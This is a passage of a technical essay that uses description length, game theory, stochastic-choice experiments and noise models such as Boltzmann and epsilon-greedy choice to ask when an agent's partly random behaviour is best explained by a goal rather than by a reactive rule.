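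An agent with two options that misses the food 90% of the time also has a short description. Listing the exceptions to "reach the food" again takes 474 bits, because there are as many ways to place 900 misses as 100. This agent plainly avoids the food, but a noise model that allows miss rates above one half describes it as an agent that tries to reach the food and usually fails. Saving bits shows that the goal is informative about the behaviour, but we must also check the miss rate to see whether the agent pursues it.

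### Pseudo-random agents, oracles and choice of language

Most computer programs that "toss coins" use a *pseudo-random generator*, a short deterministic program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. If the left-or-right agent works this way, the complexity of its actions stops growing as the run gets longer, apart from the few bits needed to state the run's length. The complexity of the simplest utility function that explains those actions stops growing too, because one can write the generator and the seed into it. Taken literally, Ngo's claim about growth is false for such an agent.

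An observer could find this function if the seed had 32 bits. There are about 4.3 billion such seeds, so a computer can try them all, and after a hundred steps usually only one still fits the observed actions. With a 128-bit seed there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need around ten trillion years. So although the short description exists, no observer could find it in practice by trying seeds, and a good generator leaves no quicker way.

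One reader of Ngo's post suggested a measure called Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Kt penalises slow searches, but it doesn't make the pseudo-random agent complex, because a generator that already has its seed is short and fast, even if finding that seed was hard.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) has a definition that suits the observer's problem better. It uses the program that gives the shortest two-part description of a random source's output, on average, within a limit $T$ on computing time. The length of this program is the source's *epiplexity* $S_T$, the structure that an observer with this much computing time can extract. The average number of bits still needed for the data is the *time-bounded entropy* $H_T$. Because the definition averages over everything the source might produce, nobody can build one lucky seed into the program.

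Suppose the agent draws a 128-bit seed at random and uses a good pseudorandom generator to produce its tosses. For an observer with a realistic time limit, the structure is the goal and the miss rate, and the entropy is about 469 bits per thousand steps, the same as if the tosses were truly random. For an observer with unlimited time, the entropy is at most 128 bits, however long the run is. So Ngo's claim still holds for the utility functions that an observer could arrive at, which are the only ones anybody could use.

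A *randomness oracle*, a source of real random numbers such as the ten-sided die, makes the agent's program shorter but doesn't shorten the record. To check that a utility function that refers to the die fits the run, one needs the rolls, and writing down a thousand of them takes about 3,322 bits, seven times as many as recording the misses. In the proof's terms, the rolls are now part of the environment $E$ and count as given. That is reasonable if the observer can see the die, but otherwise the description leaves out thousands of bits that should be counted.

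The choice of language also affects the point at which stating a goal stops shortening the description. A language made for foraging animals might state "reach the food" in five bits, while a language made for chess might need five hundred. Changing the language therefore changes the 36% figure, but the 50% limit stays the same because any goal that can be stated in a finite number of bits eventually saves more than that number if it saves a fixed fraction of a bit at every step.

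### Dennett's frames

Philosophers met the same trade-off while arguing about whether beliefs exist. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to patterns in noisy data. He began with six small pictures, or *frames*, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six. It filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with ten black, which gives five black bars. Dennett called this pattern "bar code". The program then added noise to each frame, using the same amount for two frames and a different amount for each of the others.

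Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can also send "bar code" followed by a list of exceptions. If the noise rate is the share of dots that have the wrong colour, the code from the thousand-step example gives these costs for the exceptions alone:

| Frame | Noise | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 80 |
| B | 10% | 427 |
| A and C | 25% | 735 |
| E | 33% | 828 |
| F | 50% | 905 |

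In frame F, the list of exceptions is already longer than the dot-by-dot version. In frame E, using "bar code" shortens the description only if it can be stated in fewer than 72 bits. That is easy in a language made for graphics, but in plain English text, 72 bits hold about nine letters.

Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find it. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that no description compresses. Dennett also explained why we can't compress random frames by giving each one a name and sending only the name. "F" looks much shorter than 900 bits, but a general system needs a name for every possible frame, and the longest names then take 900 bits themselves. This is a good reply to someone who invents a one-word goal for a run they have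 already seen.

According to Dennett, how people treat noise depends on what they need. If they want an exact copy, they describe the pattern in frame A as bar code with a list of exceptions. If they care that there is noise but not where it falls, "bar code with 25% noise" is enough. They can also ignore the noise and just say "bar code". Similarly, a patched utility function suits someone who wants an exact record of the agent's actions, a goal with a noise model suits someone who cares that some actions are random but not which ones, and the goal alone is enough for someone who only wants to know what the agent is after.

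Frame F causes some trouble for Dennett's definition. He thought an "indiscernible pattern" was somewhat self-contradictory, and he treated bar code in F as wiped out. But his noise was pseudo-random, as he pointed out, so a short program can print F exactly. F therefore has a real pattern under the literal definition. If the noise works by flipping dots, the program draws the bars first, so bar code is part of that pattern. Limiting the observer's computing time gives the answer Dennett wanted, provided the seed is too long to guess.

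He then imagined two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses bar code and expects to be wrong about a third of the time, as in frame E. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise. His pattern is much more complicated, but he is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown thinks his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his predictions take so little work that he can place more bets.

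Over 900 dots, specifying the exceptions takes 828 bits for Jones and about 264 for Brown. Brown's description is therefore shorter overall if his pattern takes less than about 565 bits more to state than bar code does. The longer the series, the more complex Brown's pattern can be while still giving the shorter description. But the bit count leaves out the effort of calculating each prediction, which was Jones's point. For a creature that has to act quickly, that effort may matter more than the error rate.

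Dennett went further and argued that two rival patterns can be equally good, with no deeper fact to decide between them. In his example, Jones and Brown both interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree on most but not all of what she will do, and each man attributes his wrong predictions to noise. They could even disagree about whether she will kill herself, and if one of them turned out to be right, that wouldn't settle whose interpretation was better overall.

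The same thing can happen with utility functions. Suppose that "reach the food" and "reach the shade" each take 50 bits to state and imply the same move on 980 of 1,000 steps. The agent departs from both on 90 of those steps, and on the other 20 it follows each goal ten times. Each goal then has 100 exceptions and a total of 524 bits. A description that used both goals would save only about 15 bits on the exceptions and need another 50 to state the second goal. The bit count therefore doesn't favour either goal, though they differ on which of the agent's moves were mistakes. More steps might break the tie, but Dennett's point was that they don't have to.

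*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour, and so undermines the usual justification for calling the patterns they describe real. The thousand-step run does show that predicting differs from compressing, because the goal and the miss rate give good odds for the next move without the 464 bits needed to record where the misses fell.

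*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes looking instead at how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. The examples so far have ignored this difficulty because they all started from a tidy record of lefts and rights. A real animal turns its head, hesitates and drifts, and somebody has to decide what counts as going left. With enough freedom in that decision, one could classify every miss as a move towards the food, and the simple goal would fit perfectly. But the classification rule would have to specify the 100 steps on which it reversed the ordinary meaning of left and right. If nothing else about the movements distinguished those steps, specifying them would take the same 464 bits.

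## Deciding what kind of randomness the agent shows

Recording the hundred misses in the thousand-step run took about 474 bits, whatever their cause. But the cause matters for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. If the agent acts randomly because doing so serves its goal, its random actions aren't errors, and the description doesn't need a noise model. If they are errors, we want to know whether the agent makes fewer when more is at stake.

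### Opponents who adapt

In an ordinary decision, tossing a coin never beats taking the best action, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the actions. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) points out that at least one of the best policies is therefore always deterministic. The argument assumes that the agent's probabilities don't affect what each action is worth.

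How often a player chooses each action matters against an opponent who adapts. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the opponent has worked out how often the player makes each throw but can't predict the next one. If the player always throws rock, the opponent throws paper and wins every round. If the player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent still throws paper, and the player loses 0.25 per round on average. Only a player who makes each throw a third of the time avoids losing on average.

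Game theorists call such a rule a *mixed strategy*. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, stress that the probabilities in a mixed strategy aren't arbitrary, because the structure of the game restricts them. We can therefore check whether an agent randomises in order to win. Suppose a player who wins with rock now gains two points and the opponent loses two. The best mix becomes a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, because the opponent has more reason to throw rock and paper beats it. A player who wants to win should therefore shift towards paper, while one who just throws at random will keep the same probabilities as before.

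The left-or-right agent has no such reason to act randomly. The food appears on each side with equal chance, whatever the agent's habits are, so tossing a coin can only make it miss meals.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a case in which randomising helps even though there is no opponent. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he must take the second exit from the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart, and on reaching one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

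He can't plan to "take the second exit", because he won't know when he is there. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. But suppose that at each intersection he continues with probability $p$. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so his expected utility is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives 1.25. The best choice is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3.

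Randomising helps because he needs to do different things at two places that look the same to him. The same probability applies at both, which makes his expected utility quadratic in $p$ instead of linear. A single coin toss in the bar, to decide between always exiting and never exiting, wouldn't help, because it would give him an expected utility of at most 1.

A forgetful agent can gain from randomising only if it confuses two points on the same path. Otherwise, for any random strategy, some deterministic strategy does at least as well, however much else the agent forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this result and credit it to Isbell, who published it in 1957. On Isbell's interpretation, the "driver" can also be an organisation that has to give the same simple instructions to members who act at different times.

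If the driver makes 900 trips with $p = 2/3$, about 300 end in the disastrous area, 200 at home and 400 at the motel. This behaviour follows from three simple utilities and his inability to tell the exits apart, but somebody who watched the trips without knowing about his memory might conclude that he wants to go to the motel and is rather careless. One could test whether his memory is the explanation by numbering the exits. If he still drove at random, it wouldn't be.

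Even then, the utilities and the memory limit don't quite settle what he will do. Under the plan to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so when he arrives at an intersection, he should think it is the first with probability 0.6. If he then recalculates the best probability of continuing for the rest of the trip, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect in the bar. The only probability he wouldn't want to revise in this way is 4/9, but its expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is only about 1.19.

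Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a way to avoid this conflict. Suppose the driver, at an intersection, assumes that he will exit with probability 1/3 if he reaches another one. Exiting now and continuing now are then both worth 8/5 to him, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. They didn't have a firm view on whether people should reason this way. A reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, calls their analysis questionable and argues that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, without any paradox or inconsistency. An observer who wants to predict the driver still has to decide which reasoning he uses, because he continues two-thirds of the time under one kind and less than half the time under another.

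None of this applies to the left-or-right agent. It can see the food at every step, and going to it is best whatever the agent has forgotten.

### Exploring and hedging

Agents may also act at random to learn. An agent that doesn't know which of two bushes has more berries has to try both, and a simple way to do so is to pick a bush at random now and then. When a reader raised this, Ngo replied that there are probably very few situations where actual randomness is the best way to explore.

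The linearity argument supports him. An agent with a memory and some beliefs about the bushes can work out the expected utility of any plan for trying them, such as "visit each five times, then stay with the better one". Choosing among such plans at random can't beat choosing the best plan. Designers have a good reason to use random exploration, since it is easy to program, but that doesn't make it optimal for the agent. Searching through options in random order can also protect an agent from an adversary who would otherwise put the good ones last, but there the agent again faces an opponent who adapts.

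A sensible agent should explore less as it learns more. The left-or-right agent never had anything to learn, and it misses as often at step 1,000 as at step 1.

People sometimes randomise even when they have no opponent to fool and nothing to learn. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. In one part, ten questions came up four times each, spread over forty rounds. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the experimenters told the students this in advance. The experimenters paid for only one round, drawn at random from both parts, so the students couldn't spread their risk by being paid for several different answers.

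When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, compared with 71% when the repetitions were in a row. In one of the four spread-out repetitions, students could pay one token, worth five cents, to have the computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once.

No expected-utility maximiser would pay for a coin flip between two lotteries, because the flip is worth at most as much as the better lottery, and the fee makes it worth less. Most of the students who gave different answers when a question was repeated in a row reported doing so on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify.

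One model that Agranov and Ortoleva discuss makes sense of this by giving each person several utility functions. Under each function, some sum of money is exactly as good as a given lottery, and the person values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. Suppose one lottery is worth 40 tokens under one function and 60 under another, while a second lottery is worth 60 under the first function and 40 under the other. The person therefore values each lottery at 40. A coin toss between them is worth more than 40 under both functions, so the person prefers it to either lottery. The person has a fairly simple purpose, but isn't maximising the expected value of any one utility function. An observer who insisted on a single function would have to treat these choices as errors.

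Agranov and Ortoleva classed 61% of the students as deliberate randomisers because they varied their answers both when the repetitions were far apart and when they were in a row. Another 23% varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, which fits changing tastes or mistakes. This classification assumes that tastes don't change between a question and its immediate repetition. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that if tastes can change that quickly, their repetition data don't rule out changing tastes for the 61% either. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation with a similar design. They found that conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, affected the variation, but that the difficulty of the task didn't explain it.

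### Fixed errors and errors that depend on the stakes

If the randomness serves no purpose, the description needs a noise model. The simplest is *epsilon-greedy choice*. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the best action, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of its $m$ actions at random, with equal chances. If only one action is best, then

$$P(a) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/m & \text{if } a \text{ is the best action,} \\ \varepsilon/m & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

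With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and two actions, this model describes the left-or-right agent, which goes to the food 90% of the time. Data would refute the model if they showed that the error rate changes with the stakes or that, with three or more actions, the agent makes some errors more often than others.

People's errors often do depend on the stakes. Goeree and colleagues give the example of experiments in which people judge which of two lights is brighter. People seldom get it wrong when one light is much brighter, but as the difference shrinks towards zero, they do little better than guessing. *Boltzmann choice* has this property. The agent chooses each action with probability

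$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer errors. If there are only two actions and the better one has a utility $\Delta$ higher than the other, the agent takes the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. The psychologist Duncan Luce developed this kind of model in the 1950s, and economists, following Daniel McFadden, know it as the logit model.

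| Utility gap | Boltzmann choice, $\beta = 1$ | Epsilon-greedy choice, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 90% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 90% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90% |

The percentages are the chances of taking the better action. An epsilon-greedy agent is as likely to miss a feast as a crumb.

If every meal is worth 1, however, both models fit the left-or-right agent perfectly, because an agent using Boltzmann choice with $\beta = \ln 9$ (about 2.2) also goes to the food 90% of the time. More steps of the same kind won't tell the models apart, but meals of different sizes will. The Boltzmann agent should go to the food 98.8% of the time with double meals and 75% of the time with half meals, while the epsilon-greedy agent stays at 90%. Over a hundred double meals, the Boltzmann agent should miss about one and the epsilon-greedy agent about ten.

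(This also changes what a utility function means. Doubling all the utilities makes no difference to a perfect maximiser, but it makes a Boltzmann agent more accurate unless one also halves $\beta$. So $\beta$ can't be compared between two agents until somebody has fixed the units of utility.)

One way to get Boltzmann choice is the *drift diffusion model*, which Agranov and Ortoleva use as an example of bounded rationality. The agent adds up noisy signals about which of two options is better, and chooses an option when the net total in its favour reaches $b$. If the signals arrive continuously with a variance of 1 per unit of time, and on average favour the better option by $\alpha$ times the utility gap, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, with $\beta = 2\alpha b$. The model also predicts that the agent will take longer over close decisions, so one could refute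 it by measuring decision times.

Boltzmann choice makes a prediction about menus as well. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions is

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\beta(U(a)-U(b))},$$

which doesn't depend on what else is available. Suppose equally good food lies to the left and to the right, so that the agent goes each way half the time. Now somebody clears a second path to the food on the left, right beside the first. According to the formula, the agent should take each of the three paths a third of the time, so it should go right less often than before. A real animal would probably still go right about half the time. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, count this property among the unnatural implications of assuming independent errors, and refer to a discussion by the economist Gerard Debreu from 1960.

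The lottery experiment is also evidence against the idea that errors depend only on the gap in utility. One question offered 17 tokens for certain or an even chance of 17 or 18, an average difference of half a token. Another offered either a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, or an even chance of 16 or 94, an average difference of 7.25 tokens. If utility were the number of tokens, a Boltzmann chooser would vary its answers much more on the 17-or-18 question. But when the repetitions were far apart, about 6% of the students varied their answers to that question and 39% to the other. Risk aversion could shrink the gap in the second question, but Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated utility functions that allowed for each student's attitude to risk, and the gaps still had little predictive power. Whether students varied their answers depended instead on whether one lottery was clearly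 better.

### Utility functions that change at random

In a *random utility* model the agent makes no errors at all. Each time it chooses, it draws a utility function at random and maximises it. If $A$ is the menu of available options, the probability of choosing $a$ is the probability of drawing a function that ranks $a$ above everything else in $A$:

$$P(a \mid A) = \Pr\big[\,U(a) > U(b) \text{ for every other } b \text{ in } A\,\big].$$

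Boltzmann choice is a special case in which each action's utility gets an independent random shock drawn from the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve. Epsilon-greedy choice is another, in which the agent usually ranks the actions correctly but with probability $\varepsilon$ puts them in a random order.

Choices from a single menu can't refute the general random utility model. If the left-or-right agent goes to the food 90% of the time, we can say that it draws a utility function that favours food on 90% of steps and one that disfavours it on the rest, and we can explain any other percentage the same way. To refute the model, we need to change the menu and assume that the agent's chances of drawing each utility function stay the same.

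If the agent draws its utilities from the same distribution on every menu, adding an option can't make it more likely to choose one of the old options, because any old option that is best on the larger menu is also best on the smaller one. A less obvious restriction limits how far the probability of choosing an old option can fall. Suppose an agent chooses berries over nuts 80% of the time, and berries over seeds 80% of the time. Nuts beat berries in 20% of its draws and seeds beat berries in 20%, so berries must beat both in at least 60%. If the agent picks berries only half the time when all three are available, no random utility model fits, even though adding the third option made berries less likely to be chosen, which the first restriction allows.

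In symbols, removing two options $k$ and $l$ from a menu must satisfy

$$P(j \mid A - \{k,l\}) - P(j \mid A - \{k\}) - P(j \mid A - \{l\}) + P(j \mid A) \ge 0.$$

With berries as $j$, the left-hand side is $1 - 0.8 - 0.8 + 0.5 = -0.1$. Henry Block and Jacob Marschak derived the full family of these inequalities in 1960. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that they are sufficient as well as necessary, so some random utility model fits whenever choices from every menu satisfy all of them. Haile and colleagues recommend checking the inequalities as one way to test models of noisy choice.

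The model is easier to refute if the functions are expected-utility functions over money that always rank more above less. An agent with such functions never chooses a lottery that is worse than another in every respect. It also never pays to have a coin toss choose between two lotteries, because whichever function it has drawn, the better lottery is at least as good as the toss.

### Boltzmann choice from an information cost

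Ngo expected someone to propose that a random agent maximises a simple function subject to a limit on its abilities. Boltzmann choice is one exact version of this proposal. Ortega and colleagues assume the agent starts from a default policy $Q$, such as tossing a coin, and incurs a penalty for moving away from it.

They justify the form of the cost by thinking of deliberation as search. If a fraction $p$ of all options would do, and the agent draws options at random until it finds one, it needs $1/p$ draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the cost of the search to depend continuously on $p$ and to rise as $p$ falls. They also require costs to add up when the agent narrows the search in stages, so that finding a tenth of a tenth costs twice as much as finding a tenth. Only multiples of $-\log p$ meet these conditions. The agent then chooses its policy $P$ to maximise

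$$F(P) = \sum_a P(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

which is expected utility minus the price of the information that separates $P$ from $Q$.

To find the best policy, let

$$P^*(a) = \frac{Q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b Q(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}.$$

Substituting this into $F$ and rearranging gives

$$F(P) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{P^*(a)}.$$

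The first term doesn't depend on $P$. The sum in the second term measures how far $P$ is from $P^*$, and it is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. So for positive $\beta$ the best policy is $P^*$. If $Q$ gives every action the same probability, $P^*$ is Boltzmann choice.

For the left-or-right agent, suppose a meal is worth 1, the default is a fair coin, and $\beta$ is about 2.2 as before. Using one bit of information is then equivalent to losing about 0.32 meals.

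| Chance of going to the food | Expected meals | Cost of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Going to the food every time yields more meals, but the last few aren't worth the information they take.

The agent can produce the right probabilities without calculating any of this, by using a sampling procedure that Ortega and colleagues describe. It tosses a coin to pick a direction. If the food is there, it goes that way. If not, it still goes that way with probability 1/9, and otherwise it tosses again. It reaches the food 90% of the time and needs 1.8 tosses on average.

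This agent strictly prefers to randomise, which no expected-utility maximiser does in such a setting. It does so because the information cost depends on the whole set of probabilities, which makes $F$ nonlinear in them. If each action had its own fixed cost, one could subtract that cost from the action's utility, leaving an ordinary decision with a deterministic solution.

The default policy also handles the two paths on the left. If $Q$ assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of them and 1/2 to the path on the right, the agent still goes right half the time. However, somebody has to choose $Q$, and a sufficiently peculiar $Q$ could produce almost any behaviour with very little contribution from the utility function.

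It also matters whether the agent faces a penalty for each bit of information it uses or a limit on how many bits it can use. With a fixed penalty per bit, doubling the meals makes the agent use more information and raises its accuracy to 98.8%. But if it can use at most 0.53 bits at each step, which is what 90% accuracy takes, it will use all of them whether the meal is large or small, and its accuracy will stay at 90%. From the outside, this agent looks epsilon-greedy. So a constant error rate doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to the stakes, because it may already be using all the information it can.

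A derivation like this shows that Boltzmann choice is a coherent way to pursue a goal under a limit, but it isn't evidence that a given agent does so. Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy one can construct an objective that makes it optimal, as the indicator function example showed. The evidence has to come from how the agent behaves when the stakes change, with $\beta$ and $Q$ held fixed.

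### When noise can explain anything

A noise model with enough freedom can make any goal fit the agent's behaviour. Goeree and colleagues give an example with one agent and two options, worth 1 and 2. We can treat the option worth 2 as going to the food and the option worth 1 as going the other way. The agent avoids the food 90% of the time, but we want to claim that it prefers food. We can do this by adding a random shock to the value of going the other way, equal to +2 with a probability of 90% and −18 with a probability of 10%. The shock averages zero, so it favours neither option on average. But 90% of the time it makes going the other way worth 3, so the agent avoids the food as often as we observed. Other shocks would produce any other percentage strictly between 0 and 100.

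The same behaviour is possible when both options receive shocks with the same distribution, rather than only one option receiving a shock. Suppose a pointer spins on a dial numbered from 0 to 20. The number it lands on is the shock to going to the food, and the number two places further round is the shock to going the other way. Subtracting 10 from each makes both average zero. Every number is equally likely for both options, but the shock to going the other way is higher by 2, except on the 10% of spins where it passes the top of the dial and starts again from the bottom. The agent therefore again avoids the food 90% of the time.

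Haile and colleagues proved that this works in general for *quantal response equilibrium*, a model of games that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. In this model, each player maximises their payoff plus random shocks, and correctly anticipates how often the others will make each move. The model had fitted many experiments very well, and some economists wanted it to replace the standard theory as the benchmark. Haile and colleagues showed that for any game with finitely many players and moves, and any observed frequencies in which every move occurs sometimes, there are shocks that make the model fit perfectly. This remains true if the shocks must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. A good fit in a single game is therefore uninformative unless one restricts the shocks in advance.

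If the shocks must both be independent and have the same distribution, neither example works. Neither shock is then more likely to be the larger one, so the agent chooses the better option at least half the time. Most applications make this assumption, and they usually assume Boltzmann choice in particular. But Haile and colleagues point out that even Boltzmann choice can rule out very little. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, each player has three moves, and one of them is unattractive as soon as the opponent plays at all unpredictably. Once errors are moderately rare, the model gives that move a probability of nearly zero but allows almost any split between the other two, as long as the move that standard theory predicts is at least as frequent as the remaining one.

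Researchers have also tended to estimate a new $\beta$ for each version of an experiment. According to Haile and colleagues, one study found that a fixed distribution of errors predicted poorly across different games, and another formally rejected a fixed distribution. Each new $\beta$ has to be stated, so it adds bits to the description, as a list of exceptions does.

Goeree and colleagues replied to a 2004 draft of this result. They accepted it but didn't think it made the approach empty, since one can restrict the errors to sensible ones. They leave the shocks aside and put four conditions directly on the choice probabilities. Every action must have a nonzero probability. The probabilities must change smoothly with the payoffs. If one action's payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability must rise. And an action with a higher payoff must be more likely than one with a lower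 payoff. The last condition alone excludes the food-lover who avoids food 90% of the time.

These conditions suit people judging the brightness of lights, but they would exclude an epsilon-greedy agent. Its chance of going to the food doesn't rise when the meals get bigger, and changes abruptly when a different action becomes the best one. Yet "go to the food, but toss a coin 20% of the time" can describe the agent perfectly. So the four conditions describe one plausible way of falling short of a goal, and aren't a general test of whether an agent has one.

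In the published version of their paper, Haile and colleagues answered that Goeree and colleagues had tacitly assumed, when comparing their conditions with the original model, that the distribution of shocks stays the same as the payoffs change. Without this assumption, the original model doesn't restrict how behaviour changes from one game to another.

With it, one can test the model without choosing any particular shape for the shocks. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed such a test from a set of inequalities called *cyclic monotonicity*. In the simplest case, payoffs change from $U$ to $U'$ and choice probabilities from $P$ to $P'$, and the inequality is

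$$\sum_a \big(U'(a)-U(a)\big)\big(P'(a)-P(a)\big) \ge 0.$$

Roughly, the agent must not become less likely to take actions that have become more valuable. Suppose an agent goes to single meals 90% of the time but to double meals only 80% of the time. A double meal is worth 1 more than a single meal, and missing the food is worth 0 in both cases, so the sum is $1 \times (0.8 - 0.9) = -0.1$, and no fixed distribution of shocks can reconcile these choices with the goal of eating. Allowing a different distribution for double meals would make the choices consistent with that goal, but it would do the same for any other behaviour.

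## Comparing a goal with rival explanations of the same behaviour

Describing the left-or-right agent's thousand moves with a goal and a miss rate takes about half as many bits as listing them. But the agent might just follow the rule "if the food is on the left, go left", and have no more of a goal than an automatic door does. Describing the moves with that rule also saves bits. To justify mentioning a goal, one has to compare it with explanations that don't mention one, and the result depends on the choice of rival explanations and the size of the penalty for complicated utility functions.

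### Goals and reactive rules

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare goals with rules that turn inputs directly into outputs. They call a system a *device* when they describe it by such a rule and an *agent* when they describe it by a function it optimises. The distinction comes from Dennett, who held that we predict some systems from their physical make-up and others by treating them as rational creatures with beliefs and desires.

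Newton's laws give the path of a falling stone directly, while the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without looking ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

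Orseau and colleagues don't pick a single rule or a single goal. They average over many of each:

$$M_{\text{device}} = \sum_d w_d\,P(\text{actions} \mid d), \qquad M_{\text{agent}} = \sum_u w_u\,P(\text{actions} \mid u).$$

Here $d$ ranges over rules and $u$ over utility functions, the weights in each sum add up to 1, and the observations count as given. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

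$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}.$$

A utility function needs a noise model before it can assign probabilities to actions. Orseau and colleagues use epsilon-greedy choice, but define $\varepsilon$ as the probability of taking an action that isn't best, so the left-or-right agent has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 here instead of 0.2. They average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. Suppose there are $m$ actions, $b_t$ of them are best at step $t$, and the agent misses on $k$ of $n$ steps. The average is then

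$$P(\text{actions} \mid u) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}} \prod_{\text{hits}} \frac{1}{b_t} \prod_{\text{misses}} \frac{1}{m-b_t}.$$

With two actions and no ties, only the first factor matters, and 100 misses in 1,000 steps again take 474 bits. The other factors add the bits needed to specify which of several best or several wrong actions the agent took. Under a constant utility function, every action is best, so these factors add as many bits per step as a uniform guess, and the first factor adds another $\log_2(n+1)$ bits in total.

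For the left-or-right agent, suppose a device can have one rate of going left when the food is on the left and another when it is on the right. If the food appears 500 times on each side and the agent misses it 50 times on each, the device description takes 479 bits, and the agent description is about 21 times as likely as the device description. If the devices are instead four fixed rules (towards the food, away from it, always left, always right) with one shared rate of exceptions, the ratio falls to 2. Like the thermostat, the left-or-right agent has a reactive rule that is about as simple as its goal.

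If an agent tosses a coin at every step and finds the food on exactly half of the steps on each side, the odds still favour the goal over the device by about 13 to 1. Describing the actions takes 1,005 bits with the goal and 1,008 with the device, but a bare list takes only 1,000. The odds only rank the two explanations, so one must also check whether the better one predicts the actions better than guessing.

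### Six runs in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's paths by hand. Each possible goal was to reach one of the four balloons, and all four goals had equal weight. The devices reacted to the triangle's last move and to what was in front of it (a wall, an empty square or a balloon of one of the four colours). That gives 24 situations and about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. For each situation, the device model learned from the run how often each move occurred.

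The results below are in *nats*, which are like bits but use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower number means a better explanation.

| Run | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.1 | 45.6 |
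| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 (30.3 if goals can change) |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Uniform guessing among four moves takes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats, per step. For the 25 steps in circles this comes to 34.7 nats, so attributing a goal to the triangle was worse than guessing. Guessing would have taken 91.5 nats for the roundabout path to the balloon. That path was nearly twice as long as necessary, but the goal still explained it better than the device did, by about 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach.

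The triangle's turning at walls might have seemed like wanting to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues think the behaviour stops seeming purposeful once one has the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, so the results only show that the rule explains the behaviour better than wanting a balloon does.

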